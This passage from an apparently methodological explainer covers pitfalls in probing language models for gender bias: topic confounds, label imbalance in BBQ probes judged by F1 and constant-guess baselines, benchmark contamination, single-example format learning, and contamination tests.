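The balanced test set revealed the problem. If the test sentences had contained the same correlation as the training sentences, recognising the topic would have helped the probe and probably raised its AUC. When every sentence contained a marker, the effect disappeared because the scores were already at the ceiling.

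Topic can interfere even in a balanced dataset if the model represents gender and topic along overlapping directions. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the two directions, and η the standard deviation of the variation due to topic, where other variation has a standard deviation of 1. Hai and Li show that the best trained probe then has

AUC = Φ(s*/√2), with s*² = s² (1 − ρ²η²/(1 + η²))

while a score computed along the gender direction itself has

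AUC = Φ(s/√(2(1 + ρ²η²)))

With s = 3, ρ = 0.6 and η = 3, for example, the trained probe reaches 0.96 and the gender direction only 0.85. Both would reach 0.98 if the gender and topic directions didn't overlap. The trained probe does better because it learns to subtract the variation due to topic, which a gender direction computed from word pairs can't do. Debiasing methods that remove such a direction also remove some information about topic.

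The cleanest remedy is to write every context in two versions, one for each gender, as Hai and Li did for their main experiments. With natural text, a researcher can instead sample equal numbers of women and men within each occupation, at least for the test set. She can also train a classifier on the occupation alone and use its score as a baseline. If the probe does no better, its score isn't evidence that it detects anything besides the occupation.

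### One answer dominates the labels

Suppose a model answers 1,000 ambiguous questions and chooses "can't be determined" 990 times, the stereotyped person 6 times and the other person 4 times. A probe that always predicts "can't be determined" is 99% accurate without using the hidden states.

The F1 score can reveal this problem. A label's F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are right) and recall (the share of rows with that label that the probe finds). Macro F1 is the average across labels. A probe that always guesses "can't be determined" has an F1 of 0.995 for that answer and 0 for the other two, so its macro F1 is 0.33.

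Pearman and colleagues set aside the Qwen-32B probes on BBQ and SocioEconomicQA because their F1 scores were low. Without reasoning, the model gave biased answers to only about 4 of BBQ's 2,836 ambiguous questions, so the probes had almost no examples of bias to learn from.

These scores can depend on a single test question. Five of the eight BBQ probes for Qwen-32B had a published F1 of 0.499, which is exactly what a probe would get by always giving the same answer if that answer were wrong for only one of about 425 test questions. Two other probes had perfect scores, presumably because they got that one question right.

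Some of the probes that Pearman and colleagues kept have a similar weakness. At layer 10 of QwQ, the probe matched 97.0% of the BBQ answers, the same share as a constant guess would have, and its F1 was 0.480. At layer 8 of Qwen-7B, the probe matched 91.8%, but always predicting "can't be determined" would have matched 98.4%.

A trained probe can do worse than a constant guess, probably because Pearman and colleagues gave extra weight to rare labels. The weight was inversely proportional to a label's frequency, so in the example with 1,000 questions, an error on a stereotyped answer would count 165 times as much as an error on "can't be determined". The probe then predicts the rare labels more readily, which finds more of them but also produces many false alarms. Weighting doesn't give the probe any more examples of these labels to learn from. At layer 8 of Qwen-7B, the average recall was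 0.81 but the average precision was only 0.42.

A probe can't raise its AUC by always guessing the same label, but AUC becomes very imprecise when one class is tiny. With one biased answer among 425, the AUC of a probe that scores answers at random has a standard deviation of 0.29. The researcher should therefore report how many test rows have each label, the score of a constant guess, and the recall for each label. If only a few answers are biased, she needs other questions or another model. Pearman and colleagues chose StereoSet for their detailed analysis partly because the models made more errors on it.

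### The language model may have seen the benchmark

BBQ, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are public, so a company may train a language model on them, intentionally or not. Researchers call this contamination. It differs from leakage into the probe, where the probe gains information about its test rows. A contaminated model learned from the questions before anyone built a probe, and every hidden state comes from that model, so no way of splitting the rows can remove the effect.

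Contamination has little effect on a probe for stated gender, because a word like "she" in the text already gives the label. It matters most when the label is the model's own answer. A model that has memorised "can't be determined" as the answer to BBQ's ambiguous questions may give that answer without using the information about the people in the question. A probe can then predict the answer accurately, but that accuracy may not hold for questions the model hasn't seen.

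Language models can learn from benchmarks in this way. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers deliberately added test data to a model's training text. One experiment distinguished between storing the examples and using them to score higher. Larger models used the examples more, as did models that saw them more often in training. It is harder to find out whether this has happened with a particular bias benchmark.

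#### Evidence from the models' answers

Pearman and colleagues suspect contamination in three of their four benchmarks. They report that sentences from BBQ's unambiguous contexts appeared word for word in the models' reasoning about the ambiguous versions, which don't contain those sentences. They also found that biased generalisations and appeals to outside authority occurred only in reasoning about SocioEconomicQA, the one dataset released after all five models had finished training. The models abstained, by choosing the "unknown" answer, especially often on BBQ.

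The copied sentences are the strongest evidence, since a model is unlikely to produce the same sentence by chance. But Pearman and colleagues don't report how often the models copied sentences, and the models also made up some contexts.

The difference between the datasets is weaker evidence. SocioEconomicQA contains direct questions about whether women or men miss bill payments, which invite statistics and generalisations more than a BBQ scene about two people does. The researchers also used classifiers trained on 257 hand-labeled examples to identify these kinds of reasoning. If most of the biased examples came from SocioEconomicQA, the classifiers may have learned to recognise that dataset's subject matter.

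The rates of abstention don't follow the pattern that contamination predicts. This table gives the share of "unknown" answers without reasoning:

| Model | BBQ | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | SocioEconomicQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 43% | 46% | 32% | 22% |
| Mistral-7B | 64% | 69% | 60% | 65% |
| Qwen-7B | 95% | 47% | 53% | 85% |
| Qwen-32B | 99.9% | 92% | 79% | 97% |
| QwQ | 98% | 73% | 55% | 85% |

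If familiarity were the main cause of abstention, the models should abstain least often on SocioEconomicQA, which is new. Only Llama-8B did. The other four models abstained more often on it than on StereoSet, which is years older. StereoSet's grammatical errors may be part of the reason, since the models sometimes used them to rule out an answer. Another table in the paper has quite different figures for Qwen-7B and QwQ, but ranks the datasets in the same order.

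#### Learning the format instead of the questions

A model can also do well on BBQ without having memorised its questions. In *One Example Is Enough to Pass Fairness Benchmarks*, Deng, Arif and colleagues (2026) used a single BBQ example to improve the score of Qwen 2.5 7B Base, a version not trained as an assistant. Training the model on the example with reinforcement learning raised its BBQ accuracy from 79.9% to 92.9%, and putting the example in the prompt instead raised it to 99.0%. The assistant version of the model, which had gone through large-scale training, scored 96.1%.

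Deng and colleagues conclude that the model learns one general rule from the example, which is to answer "not enough information" when the context doesn't single anyone out. The rule carried over to other benchmarks. Training on a single example raised accuracy on CrowS-Pairs from 40.1% to 65.6%, averaged across eight different examples. The base model may have seen BBQ too, in which case the example could also have made memorised answers easier to retrieve. Some of the other gains are less impressive than they look. Mistral-7B went from 0.0% to 97.8%, but the untrained model probably wasn't answering in the required format, since it scored zero on multiple-choice questions.

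A probe that predicts the model's answers on BBQ may detect that the context lacks evidence, whether the model memorised the questions or learned the rule. Its accuracy would then reveal little about gender.

#### Tests for contamination

*Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025) used a method called Min-K% Prob to check whether its models had already seen four bias datasets, including BBQ, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. The method examines the words in a text that the model rates as least probable. A text from the training data should contain few words to which the model assigns a very low probability. The test found no suspicious examples, and the paper considers it extremely unlikely that the models had seen the data.

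A negative contamination test probably shouldn't be taken as proof that a text was absent from a model's training data, just as a probe's score of 0.5 doesn't prove that a model is unbiased. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki and Kanoulas, 2026) compared leading methods for detecting, without access to a model's internals, whether a text was in its training data. All of them had an AUC of about 0.5 across several models, no better than guessing. This result may not apply to Min-K% Prob, which needs the probability the model gives each word.

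New test material is a better safeguard. A researcher can train her probe on a public benchmark and test it on unpublished questions she wrote herself. If the probe does much worse on her questions, it may have depended on the model's familiarity with the benchmark, though differences in wording could also be responsible.

Keeping test material out of a model's training data takes some effort. *WinoPron* (2024), a dataset for testing how models interpret pronouns, isn't available as plain text, so programs that collect training data are less likely to pick it up. The paper also avoids testing closed models whose providers might keep the questions for training. It still advises caution with any model trained on data from after August 2024.
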